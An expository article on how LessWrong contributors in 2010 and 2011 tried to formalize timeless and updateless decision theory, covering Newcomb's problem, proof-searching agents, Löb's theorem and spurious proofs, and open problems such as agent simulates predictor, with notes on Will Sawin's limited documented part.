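# Will Sawin and the effort to formalize updateless and timeless decision theory on LessWrong

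## What timeless and updateless decision theory left undefined

Will Sawin is a mathematician at Princeton University who works largely on number theory. A July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced a theorem about probabilities for mathematical statements, which he wrote up with Abram Demski, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). His part in earlier work on decision theory is harder to document, because no text on the subject from 2010 or 2011 has turned up under his name, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists none among his publications.

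That earlier work took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants, and two regulars of the forum proposed ways to rebuild it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), wanted an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it runs, an approach he called timeless decision theory (TDT). Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wanted an agent to follow the policy, a rule assigning an action to every possible observation, that looks best by its prior beliefs, without first updating on what it observes. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Both theories give attractive answers to well-known puzzles, but in 2010 nobody could have written either as a working program, for reasons the founding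 texts state fairly openly.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version Yudkowsky (2010) gives in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a being called the Predictor, with a perfect record over a thousand earlier games, offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The player may take box B alone or take both. The Predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the player chooses. It puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves box B empty if it expects the player to take both.

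| | Predictor expected "only B" | Predictor expected "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the action with the best expected physical effect. Box B is already full or empty, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so a causal agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only box B, and gets the $1,000,000 in 99% of cases.

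Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. EDT uses p(outcome | action), the probability of the outcome given that the action is taken. CDT uses p(outcome | do(action)), the probability of the outcome if an outside intervention set the action.

EDT also has a problem case. In Yudkowsky's version, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10% of those who don't, because a gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing gum lowers the risk for both groups, but EDT seems to advise against it because chewing is evidence of carrying the gene. Some defenders of EDT argue that their agent would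 chew after all (the "tickle defense"), but they say the same argument leads it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky kept the causal graphs used in causal decision theory but changed what goes into them. A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To predict what an action would cause, one cuts the arrows leading into the action's node, sets the node's value directly, and follows the arrows leading out to trace the effects.

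Yudkowsky added a node to causal graphs for the output of a computation. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected both machines completely but knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and gives each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays are independent once the machines are fully known, so the chance that both show 669186 comes out at 25%. This is wrong because the displays will agree. The added node has arrows to both displays and represents logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that are already settled but not yet worked out.

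An agent's decision can have a node of this sort too. Take Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. The Predictor copies Andy, runs the copy through the choice and fills box B according to what the copy does; later the real Andy chooses. A causal agent in Andy's place operates on the node for its own physical action, and box B stays as it was. A timeless agent operates one level up, on the node for the computation that Andy and the copy share. Setting that node to "only B" changes what both of them do, and box B holds a million dollars. Setting it to "both" leaves $1,000. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a forum post that preceded the longer paper, Yudkowsky gave the rule in one line. Choose the action A that maximizes

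Σ_O U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

where O runs over outcomes, U(O) is the value of an outcome, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow", worked out by surgery on the graph. The same rule has the agent chew gum. The gene may affect which computation a person's brain runs, but it has no arrow into the output of that computation, so deciding to abstain would not remove the gene and would only forgo the protection.

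Yudkowsky's main argument for the change concerns consistency. Suppose Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand games. When another player takes only box B, Bob correctly expects it to contain a million dollars. On his own turn, he makes an exception of himself, treating his decision as independent of its causes and calculating that box B will be empty even if he takes it alone. Causal theorists reply, as Yudkowsky fairly reports, that the proper test is to let an outside force unknown to the Predictor press the button, in which case taking both boxes does pay more. No observation settles this, because the dispute is about what would have followed from choices nobody made. But a timeless agent can try the other action once, out of curiosity, and get the result it predicted for that action, whereas a causal agent that tries box B alone finds a million dollars where it had predicted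 nothing.

A deterministic computation has only one output, so if Andy's computation outputs "only B", a world in which it outputs "both" is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 = 5. Yet Andy has to weigh that world in order to choose. A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has, and TDT needs one for every option except the one the agent ends up taking. Yudkowsky answers that the agent doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. That explains why the agent sees no contradiction while it deliberates, but not how to calculate what an impossible world contains.

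### Updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) starts from programs instead of graphs. The agent is a program S with access to its own source code. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program that calls S as a subroutine and may also contain copies of S, or predictors whose results depend on what S does. For each possible Y, the agent estimates how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the Y whose consequences it likes best. If the agent is unsure which program describes its world, it uses a list of possible programs and has preferences over how they all run.

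The agent never removes programs from its list when it observes something. If a program never calls S with input X, and nothing in it depends on S's output, the agent can ignore that program because the choice makes no difference to it. In ordinary cases this gives the same result as updating. In Dai's example, the agent predicts each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls. The outputs that score best on average are the familiar probabilities of drawing red, the number of red balls remaining divided by the total remaining.

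Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short technical note, wrote the mature form of the theory as a formula. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is one complete history of the world-programs (how every program on the list runs from start to finish), U(E) is the value the agent puts on that history, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would be the actual history if the agent followed f. For each policy, these probabilities sum to 1 over all histories. Before it considers its input, the agent calculates EU for every policy and chooses the one with the highest EU, f*. When it receives X, it returns f*(X).

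Counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), illustrates the missing update. Omega, an honest being that predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. Paying now just loses $100, but before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

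A UDT agent pays, because it still ranks policies as it would have before the toss. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents refuse, and the answer under TDT "seems undefined". Nesov asked whether paying is good judgment. A reader of the post imagined a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, where a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. Paying is then the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds 10,000 × p, or when p is below about 33%. So the recommendation depends on the prior, and an updateless agent can't drop No-mega from the calculation just because Omega turned up.

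It also depends on M. Suppose the agent thinks its choice to pay raises the probability that Omega predicted payment by d. Paying gains 0.5 × $10,000 × d and costs 0.5 × $100, so it is worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.01. This threshold is low, but the agent still needs a way to determine d.

### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's 2009 version did not yet rank policies. It took the input X as given and looked for the best single output:

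EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

An agent that chooses each output this way does not always end up with the best overall policy, though Dai had assumed it would. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. Omega also simulates a twin of the agent that sees the opposite result, and pays only if the twin names the same sum. The best policy is always to take $20. But an agent that has seen heads and is choosing one output has to guess what the twin does on tails, because the twin runs the same program on a different input and may answer differently. If r is the probability that the twin takes $10, whatever the agent does, then choosing $10 is worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − r). If r is above two thirds, the agent takes $10. The twin reasons identically on tails and also takes $10, so both guess correctly, but the agent gets $10 when it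 could have had $20.

In Dai's own, harsher example from February 2010, Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 only if one picks option A and the other picks option B. Copy 1 can't tell from its own choice what copy 2 will do, so A and B look equally good. If both copies break the tie the same way, both get nothing. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong describes this fault as a failure to coordinate. Dai's repair, UDT1.1, is McAllister's formula for EU(f). Of the four possible policies here, the two in which the copies choose differently are each worth $20 in total, and the other two are worth $0. Both copies run the same calculation, which doesn't involve their numbers, so they settle on the same one of the two good policies. Each copy uses its number only afterward, to look up which option that policy assigns to it.

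McAllister's definition requires only that M be a probability, so the original UDT formula doesn't determine what an agent should do. A designer could pick an M under which copy 1 expects to do well with A and copy 2 expects to do well with B, and the formula would then give the right result. In that sense the original UDT was never broken, but the designer would have chosen M to fit the answer.

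### The missing subroutine and the missing graph

The first thing the theories left undefined is M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Dai assumed that the agent has one and said that how to handle logical uncertainty was an open problem. Dai considered even maximizing expected utility over mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. McAllister adds that Dai does not explain how M works, including how much of the world-programs' source code it can inspect. Every verdict above depends on M. The same formula has a UDT agent take one box if M ties the Predictor's guess to the agent's policy, and two if M treats the guess as already fixed.

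Ordinary probability theory won't supply M. Its rules require probability 1 for anything provable, and the output of a program that halts is provable from its source code. An agent that obeyed those rules would give its actual output probability 1 and every alternative probability 0, and conditioning on an event of probability 0 is undefined. M has to come from an account of how agents reason before they have worked everything out, and Sawin and Demski's theorem belongs to that subject.

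TDT has a different gap, which is that Yudkowsky gave no rule for drawing the graph. When the Predictor runs an exact copy of Andy, one shared node is clearly right, and Yudkowsky extends this to a Predictor running different code, provided Andy's output logically implies the matching prediction. But somebody has to establish the implication, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. The graph is even harder to draw when the Predictor reasons about Andy in outline, without simulating him, and is right nine times in ten. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* Yudkowsky conceded "visible incompletenesses" in generating graphs for computations that depend on one another, correlate uncertainly or reason abstractly about each other. He argued that CDT is worse off, since it doesn't explain where its counterfactuals come from, and that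 in philosophers' puzzles the story usually supplies the structure. That is a fair answer for puzzles, but a program has no story to read the arrows from. The 2010 paper doesn't close the gap. It suggests that one "ask a human mathematician" for prior probabilities over computations, and it puts off the formal statement of the algorithm.

There isn't even agreement that a graph is the right object. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI recalling that Dai did not endorse counterfactuals built on causal graphs and wanted ones that come from conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution. That would make the graph unnecessary, but everything would again depend on M. In 2010 forum members began trying a third approach, in which agents search for proofs about the consequences of each of their actions.

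## How an agent can choose by searching for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, set out the basic model in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The post began as an email to the decision-theory-workshop mailing list. He claimed credit only for the exact formulation and attributed the ideas behind it to Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky.

As in Dai's theory, the world is a program that calls the agent. Here world() takes no input and returns the utility, agent() returns a number standing for an action, and the agent has the source code of both. Nothing is random or hidden, so world() will return one particular number. The task is to write an agent that makes this number as high as possible in many different worlds, without knowing beforehand which one it will face. Slepnev's agent works in two steps:

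1. Go through all proofs up to a fixed maximum length, and collect every theorem of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U".
2. Find the theorem with the highest U, and return its A.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which is strong enough to reason about what programs do.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Let action 1 be taking only box B and action 2 be taking both boxes. Newcomb's problem then needs three lines:

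```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() stands for the Predictor's forecast and the second for the player's choice. If agent() returns 1, then box_b is 1,000,000, the player leaves box A behind, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, then box_b is 0 and world() returns 1,000. Both implications have short proofs that use only the code of world(). The agent finds these proofs, compares the payoffs, returns 1 and gets the million.

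A reader pointed out that replacing both calls with a constant and trying each constant in turn would give the same answer. Slepnev conceded that his agent adds little in a case this simple. The agent is more useful when the Predictor runs a differently written program, agent2(). If there is a short enough proof that agent2() returns the same value as agent(), the agent can find it and reason as before. TDT needs somebody to draw a shared node for the two computations, whereas this agent searches for the connection itself.

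### Why an implication can stand in for a counterfactual

In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true. The agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1, so "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" is true, but so is "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000". This makes implication an odd substitute for a logical counterfactual.

The method works because the agent returns the action with the highest proved payoff, which makes the premise of that theorem true. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, world() then returns the payoff stated in the theorem. The agent never tests the theorems about the actions it rejects, but those theorems can't overstate the payoff either. Suppose PA proved that action 2 leads to $1,000 and also that it leads to $5. Since world() returns only one number, action 2 would then imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything,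 including a payoff of ten billion dollars. The agent would find that theorem too, return 2 and collect $1,000, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA is sound and the slightly longer proof of the ten-billion-dollar payoff would still fit within the limit, the agent finds only one payoff for each action.

Another reader asked why the agent can't follow this argument, conclude that it will return 1, and then prove any payoff at all for action 2. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A complete record of the agent's run would also prove what it returns, but that proof is far longer than any the agent examines. Because the agent's search is too short to reveal its own choice, it can consider an action it will never take.

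The thread also describes a problem with replacing proofs with Dai's "mathematical intuition", the M in UDT's formula. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a bad M assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Scoring M on how much probability it assigns to false statements would therefore not reveal the error.

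### The $5 and $10 problem

Proofs can mislead an agent in the same way. A proof that an action leads to a bad result is spurious if it is valid only because the agent never takes that action. Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein, another forum member, with first noticing that such proofs are a problem for UDT.

In the usual illustration, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the agent a simple program. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y", where A is the agent and U is the universe, which pays the amount the agent takes. If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would pay more.

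The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. Now let P be the sentence "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
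2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can establish this by inspecting the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

A real agent has to stop searching at some proof length k, but the argument still applies because Löb's theorem has a bounded form, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states following work by Critch. Suppose the system can verify, for all large enough k, that a proof of P of length at most k would make P true. Then for every k above some threshold, P has a proof of length at most k, so letting the agent search longer doesn't prevent the mistake.

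The same circularity can be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate, a result that relies on Löb's theorem. It contrasts them with programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

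Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Slepnev's 2010 agent has no such bias. On this problem it would finish its search, find the short proof that the $10 bill pays $10, and take it. An agent that checks short proofs first and acts on the first ones it finds would also do well. But if the universe runs a long calculation before paying the $10, a proof that the bill pays $10 has to follow that calculation. A spurious proof only has to show that the agent never takes the $10, so it can skip the calculation and may be shorter.

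Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built a case in which the proof search is malicious. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action, and it acts on any valid proof that some action is best. A separate program supplies the proof, and it looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The agent checks it, correctly finds it valid, and takes action 1. In the comments, Nesov blamed the program's selectiveness, because an ordinary search accepts any proof, while this one ignores the natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one. So checking that a proof is valid isn't enough, because the agent's choice also depends on how the proof was selected.

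*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the argument works only if PA can prove that the agent would find the spurious proof before the honest one. An agent that knows its own search order may therefore do worse than one that doesn't.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that adding some uncertainty may not prevent the usual mistake. It is a natural remedy, since no real machine can be sure its hardware will work, but an agent 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 problem can still make the mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce bad counterfactuals. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be insane in that case, so it keeps turning left.

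Slepnev also objected to using randomness in problems where the agent has copies. If the player and the Predictor's copy of the player in Newcomb's problem make the same random slips, the problem's author has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If they slip independently, the player's slips give no evidence about the forecast, and the agent reasons much like a causal decision theorist.

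### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's repair was to add a step before the agent compares payoffs. The agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. In a sound system no such proof exists, because the agent's response would make the proved sentence false. This rules out spurious proofs that start from a proof that the agent will avoid an action.

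Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011, and Slepnev published a version that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that looks for a proof of a sentence, and stops when it finds one, stops only if the sentence is provable. The agent can therefore use the oracle to find out whether a proof exists, however long it is. Slepnev wanted an oracle because the length limit in his 2010 agent was a "magic constant" that no feature of the world determined, but without a limit an ordinary search might stop at a silly proof before reaching a serious one.

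The new agent has three steps:

1. If PA proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the universe's code alone that action 1 pays $1,000,000 and action 2 pays $1,000. Suppose it also proved that action 1 pays $42. The two payoffs are incompatible, so PA would prove that the agent does not take action 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, and PA would be unsound. So the agent finds only the right payoffs and takes one box. Slepnev also used this to define the best action as the one PA proves to be best, if there is one.

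Benson-Tilsen found the repair unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen's main theorem suggests that the rule is hard to avoid. The theorem concerns agents that use an oracle to test possible payoffs for each action in a known order, and keep the first payoff they can prove. Such an agent ends up with the $5 if it first tests whether the $10 bill pays $0 and whether the $5 bill pays $5. To guarantee the best result whatever the actions pay, the agent must first test, for every action, a payoff at least as high as any the universe could give. This has much the same effect as playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent would avoid an action, it would also prove that the action had this high payoff, and the agent would favor that action.

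Even then, some misleading implications remain. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would have yielded 10, but PA proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 0. If the agent took action 1, PA could prove both that it did and that action 1 yields 10. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent, so action 1 would yield 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Playing chicken doesn't block this kind of error, because PA can't prove that the agent avoids action 1.

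The oracle model also has narrower limits. No computer can contain a halting oracle. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) adds that step 3 assumes the agent can always tell which of two payoffs is higher, an assumption that fails for arbitrary real numbers. Slepnev thought the model worked only for "fair" problems, where easy proofs link each action to a payoff. It handles a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs, but he had "no foothold at all" when the payoffs differed. Another unfair case, agent simulates predictor, became a focus of discussion on the forum in 2011.

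### Drescher's objection to timeless decision theory

TDT is meant to avoid false premises altogether by doing surgery on a graph, which requires a rule for what depends on what. When the computer scientist Gary Drescher asked for one, Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on the agent's computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets one infer new facts about D's output. Drescher's reply became a forum post, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010).

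Drescher's counterexample is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The Predictor works out whether each of two statements is true. D is the statement that the player would take only box B on seeing a million dollars in it. E is the statement that a certain very distant digit of pi is zero, to which the player can only give a probability of 10%. The Predictor puts the million in box B if exactly one of D and E is true. The player sees the million.

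The player now knows that exactly one of the two is true. D is true and the digit is not zero if she takes only box B, while D is false and the digit is zero if she takes both boxes. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi depends on her choice. The million is in box B either way, so under the theory she should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. But players who reason this way see the million only 10% of the time, while players who would take one box see it 90% of the time. If everyone takes both boxes when box B is empty, the two-boxers average $101,000 and the one-boxers $900,100.

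Logic gives the player no reason to hold the digit of pi fixed and let the contents of the box vary rather than do the reverse. Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two approaches. One was to make a graph of mathematics that records which facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical facts learned by looking at the world differently from those learned by reasoning. The player learned that exactly one of D and E is true by looking into a box, so the graph should have arrows from D and from E to the box. Changing her decision then changes D and the contents of the box, but not the digit of pi.

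This gives the right answer, and Yudkowsky found that it also helped with another puzzle. In that puzzle, a reliable being tells an agent that its choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma will match its opponent's, but the opponent is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The agent shouldn't think that cooperating would change the paper, and under the new rule it doesn't, because the being learned of the match by observing both choices after they were made. Yudkowsky still admitted that the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc".

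Drescher doubted that reasoning could be kept separate from observation. He asked whether a person who reads a theorem off the screen of an automatic theorem prover has learned it by mathematics or by looking at a screen. The Predictor could also prove that the box holds a million dollars and tell the player so while her eyes are shut. Drescher also suspected that the argument was circular, because the arrows were supposed to follow from a definition of dependence, and Yudkowsky was now using them to determine what depends on what. Drescher asked why someone who had a general method for working out mathematical counterfactuals shouldn't apply it directly to the decision and drop the graph.

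UDT comes closer to doing that. An updateless agent compares the two policies' average payoffs, $900,100 and $101,000, before it looks in the box, and so it takes one box. But those averages use a 10% probability for a digit of pi that is already settled. Slepnev's 2010 agent has no way to use such a probability. It can't prove what either policy pays until it can work out the digit.

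## The LessWrong discussion of 2010 and 2011 and Sawin's part in it

### What can be traced to Sawin

Sawin wrote on LessWrong, but his post *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* is about ethics. He argues that some statements about what should be done can't be reduced, by definition, to statements about the physical world. He disputes a remark by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser) that an "ought" claim concerns either the world as it is or a world that doesn't exist, and that the second kind soon bores him. Sawin guesses that lukeprog is mainly interested in what to do with the options in front of him, and so in what he ought to do. That question is close to decision theory, but no post or comment by Sawin on TDT or UDT from 2010 or 2011 has turned up, and his views on them at the time are unknown.

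The only later trace of Sawin's involvement is in a discussion of halting-oracle agents, where a participant recalled learning from him that an agent can play chicken "implicitly" and thought he had credited the idea to somebody else. An agent plays chicken implicitly if it tests the highest payoffs first, as Benson-Tilsen's theorem requires. So Sawin knew this work well enough to pass on one of its finer points, but the recollection doesn't date the conversation or show that he invented any of it.

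The forum is also an incomplete record, because much of the work went on by email on the decision-theory-workshop list. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov said that list members had tried various conditions under which an agent is sure to find the proofs its designer intended. A reader of the same post proposed a test for misleading implications, which would call one "silly" if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise or prove its conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that the list had already considered this test and that he could defeat it by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. When readers urged him to publish the halting-oracle result, he suggested Dai and Drescher as coauthors alongside Nesov and himself. This gives some idea of whom he saw as the main contributors, but doesn't show who else wrote to the list.

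### Slepnev's five open problems

In November 2010, Slepnev gave the clearest public statement of what remained to be done. Writing as cousin_it (2010), he had presented Dai's theory to newcomers in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, while admitting that he was still undecided about accepting it. When a reader called ata asked which problems were still open, Slepnev listed five. Nesov went through them the same day or soon after and thought several were not real problems. Dai replied to Nesov in 2023 because he wanted to cite the list and worried that others would find Nesov's comment and wonder what the answers were.

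| Problem | Nesov's view, 2010 | Dai's view, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A causal agent among timeless agents | Already resolved | Open |
| Agent simulates predictor | The predictor is a fixed object | Open |
| The $10 demand game | The weaker player is a fixed object | Open |
| A bonus that depends on whether arithmetic is inconsistent | The better action is clear, given a way to compare sets of outcomes | Not sure |
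| Games between programs that know each other's code | Out of reach without a theory of logical uncertainty | Open |

Slepnev called the first problem "2TDT-1CDT". Dai's version starts with a group of timeless agents, one of which mutates into a causal agent. Everyone knows that one has mutated, but not which one. Two members drawn at random then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a group of 100, a timeless agent has a 98 in 99 chance of facing another timeless agent, so it cooperates and averages about 1.98. The causal agent betrays its opponent and always gets 3.

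The mutant would have good reason to avoid becoming a timeless agent or handing its decisions to one, and Dai asked how people can know they are not in the mutant's position. According to Dai, Yudkowsky also came to think this might be a real issue. Dai didn't conclude that TDT is wrong.

### Agent simulates predictor

In the usual Newcomb's problem, the Predictor knows more than the player. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the player is a program with far more computing power than the Predictor, so it can run the Predictor's whole calculation and learn what is in box B before it chooses. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whatever box B holds. The Predictor can work that out without simulating anything, so it leaves box B empty and the player gets only $1,000. A human who can't do the calculation and takes only box B gets $1 million.

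Slepnev devoted a 2011 post to the problem, with programs for the Predictor and the agent. The Predictor searches for a proof, up to some length, that the agent will take only box B, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent searches through much longer proofs. If the Predictor found its proof, the agent could repeat the search, establish that the box is full, prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and take both. The Predictor would then have proved something false, which can't happen in a sound system. So the Predictor finds no proof and the box stays empty. The agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,000 and that taking only box B pays $0. Both theorems are true, but the second doesn't give the payoff of a program that reliably takes only box B.

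LessWrong's index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists seven later posts on the problem. One complication, raised in the discussion of orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, is that the agent's formal system can't prove that the Predictor's system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the agent will take one box, so its forecasts would be worthless, and one could argue that an agent with this doubt is right to take both boxes. The agent's theorems are still worryingly lopsided, because it proves that taking only box B leads to $0 and never proves that this leads to $1,000,000. If it proved both statements or neither, its theorems would not favor the wrong answer.

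Ata suggested in cousin_it's thread that an agent that expects to lose by simulating the Predictor could decide not to, knowing that the Predictor will foresee this too. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that solves the puzzle automatically, not just to solve this one puzzle, and the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking".

Ata then asked whether an updateless agent wouldn't take one box even if it could see the contents, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging. Leaving the $1,000 behind would make the worlds in which box B is full more likely. The existing programs would not do this, because they could not prove that taking one box leads the Predictor to expect it. The Predictor can foresee only a decision that takes little computation to reach, and the agent doesn't "know", as Slepnev put it, that it will use only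 a small fraction of its resources. He thought that a different implementation might get around this.

### The demand game

The third problem, which Slepnev called the "stupid winner paradox", has the same structure, with a second player in place of the Predictor. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to more than $10, both get nothing; otherwise each gets what they wrote. Two superintelligences can presumably agree on $5 each. But a human facing a superintelligence can write $9. The superintelligence predicts this and writes $1, the most it can still get.

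The human doesn't need to be sure how the superintelligence reasons. Suppose that with probability q it adapts to the number it predicts the human will write, and otherwise it writes $5 regardless. Writing $5 earns the human $5 in both cases. Writing $9 earns $9 if the superintelligence adapts and nothing if it doesn't, so it is the better choice when 9q is more than 5, or q is above about 56%.

An agent of the kind Slepnev had formalized proves that the human writes $9, proves that writing $1 then pays $1 and writing $5 pays nothing, and picks the $1. Ideally, a superintelligence would anticipate this and refuse to be the sort of player that gives in, since if it were known to write $5 no matter what, the human's best reply would be $5 as well. The difficulty is writing an algorithm that reasons this way.

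### Is the weaker player a fixed object?

Nesov rejected the second and third problems for the same reason. If the Predictor's forecast doesn't depend on what the agent decides, the Predictor is in effect a rock, and the agent can only choose the best response to it. Whoever stated the problem had argued, from outside the Predictor's own decision process, that it must be a "two-boxing rock" rather than a one-boxing one. The human in the demand game is likewise a "$9 rock", so getting $1 from it is unsurprising.

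Drescher granted that the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision in the sense of "depend" used in UDT at the time. But he questioned whether that sense was the right one for making decisions, and said its use in UDT was not enough reason to accept it. Nesov replied that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might turn out to be strong enough to settle this case too. Slepnev sided with Drescher because a human like himself can win in this situation and a UDT agent can't.

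Nesov thought that comparison was a mistake because the human and the UDT agent face separate problems. The human faces a Predictor that expects one box, and the UDT agent faces one that expects two. The fact that one agent is paid more doesn't show how either should choose in the problem it has. Nesov called the error of comparing problems according to which agent is in them "explicit dependence bias".

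This is partly right, because an agent in the middle of a problem can't turn itself into a different program. But Nesov granted that choosing which AI to build and entrust with one's decision is a proper decision problem. A builder who expects the machine to meet weak predictors can choose between one that will find box B empty and one that will find it full, but still needs to know how to write the second.

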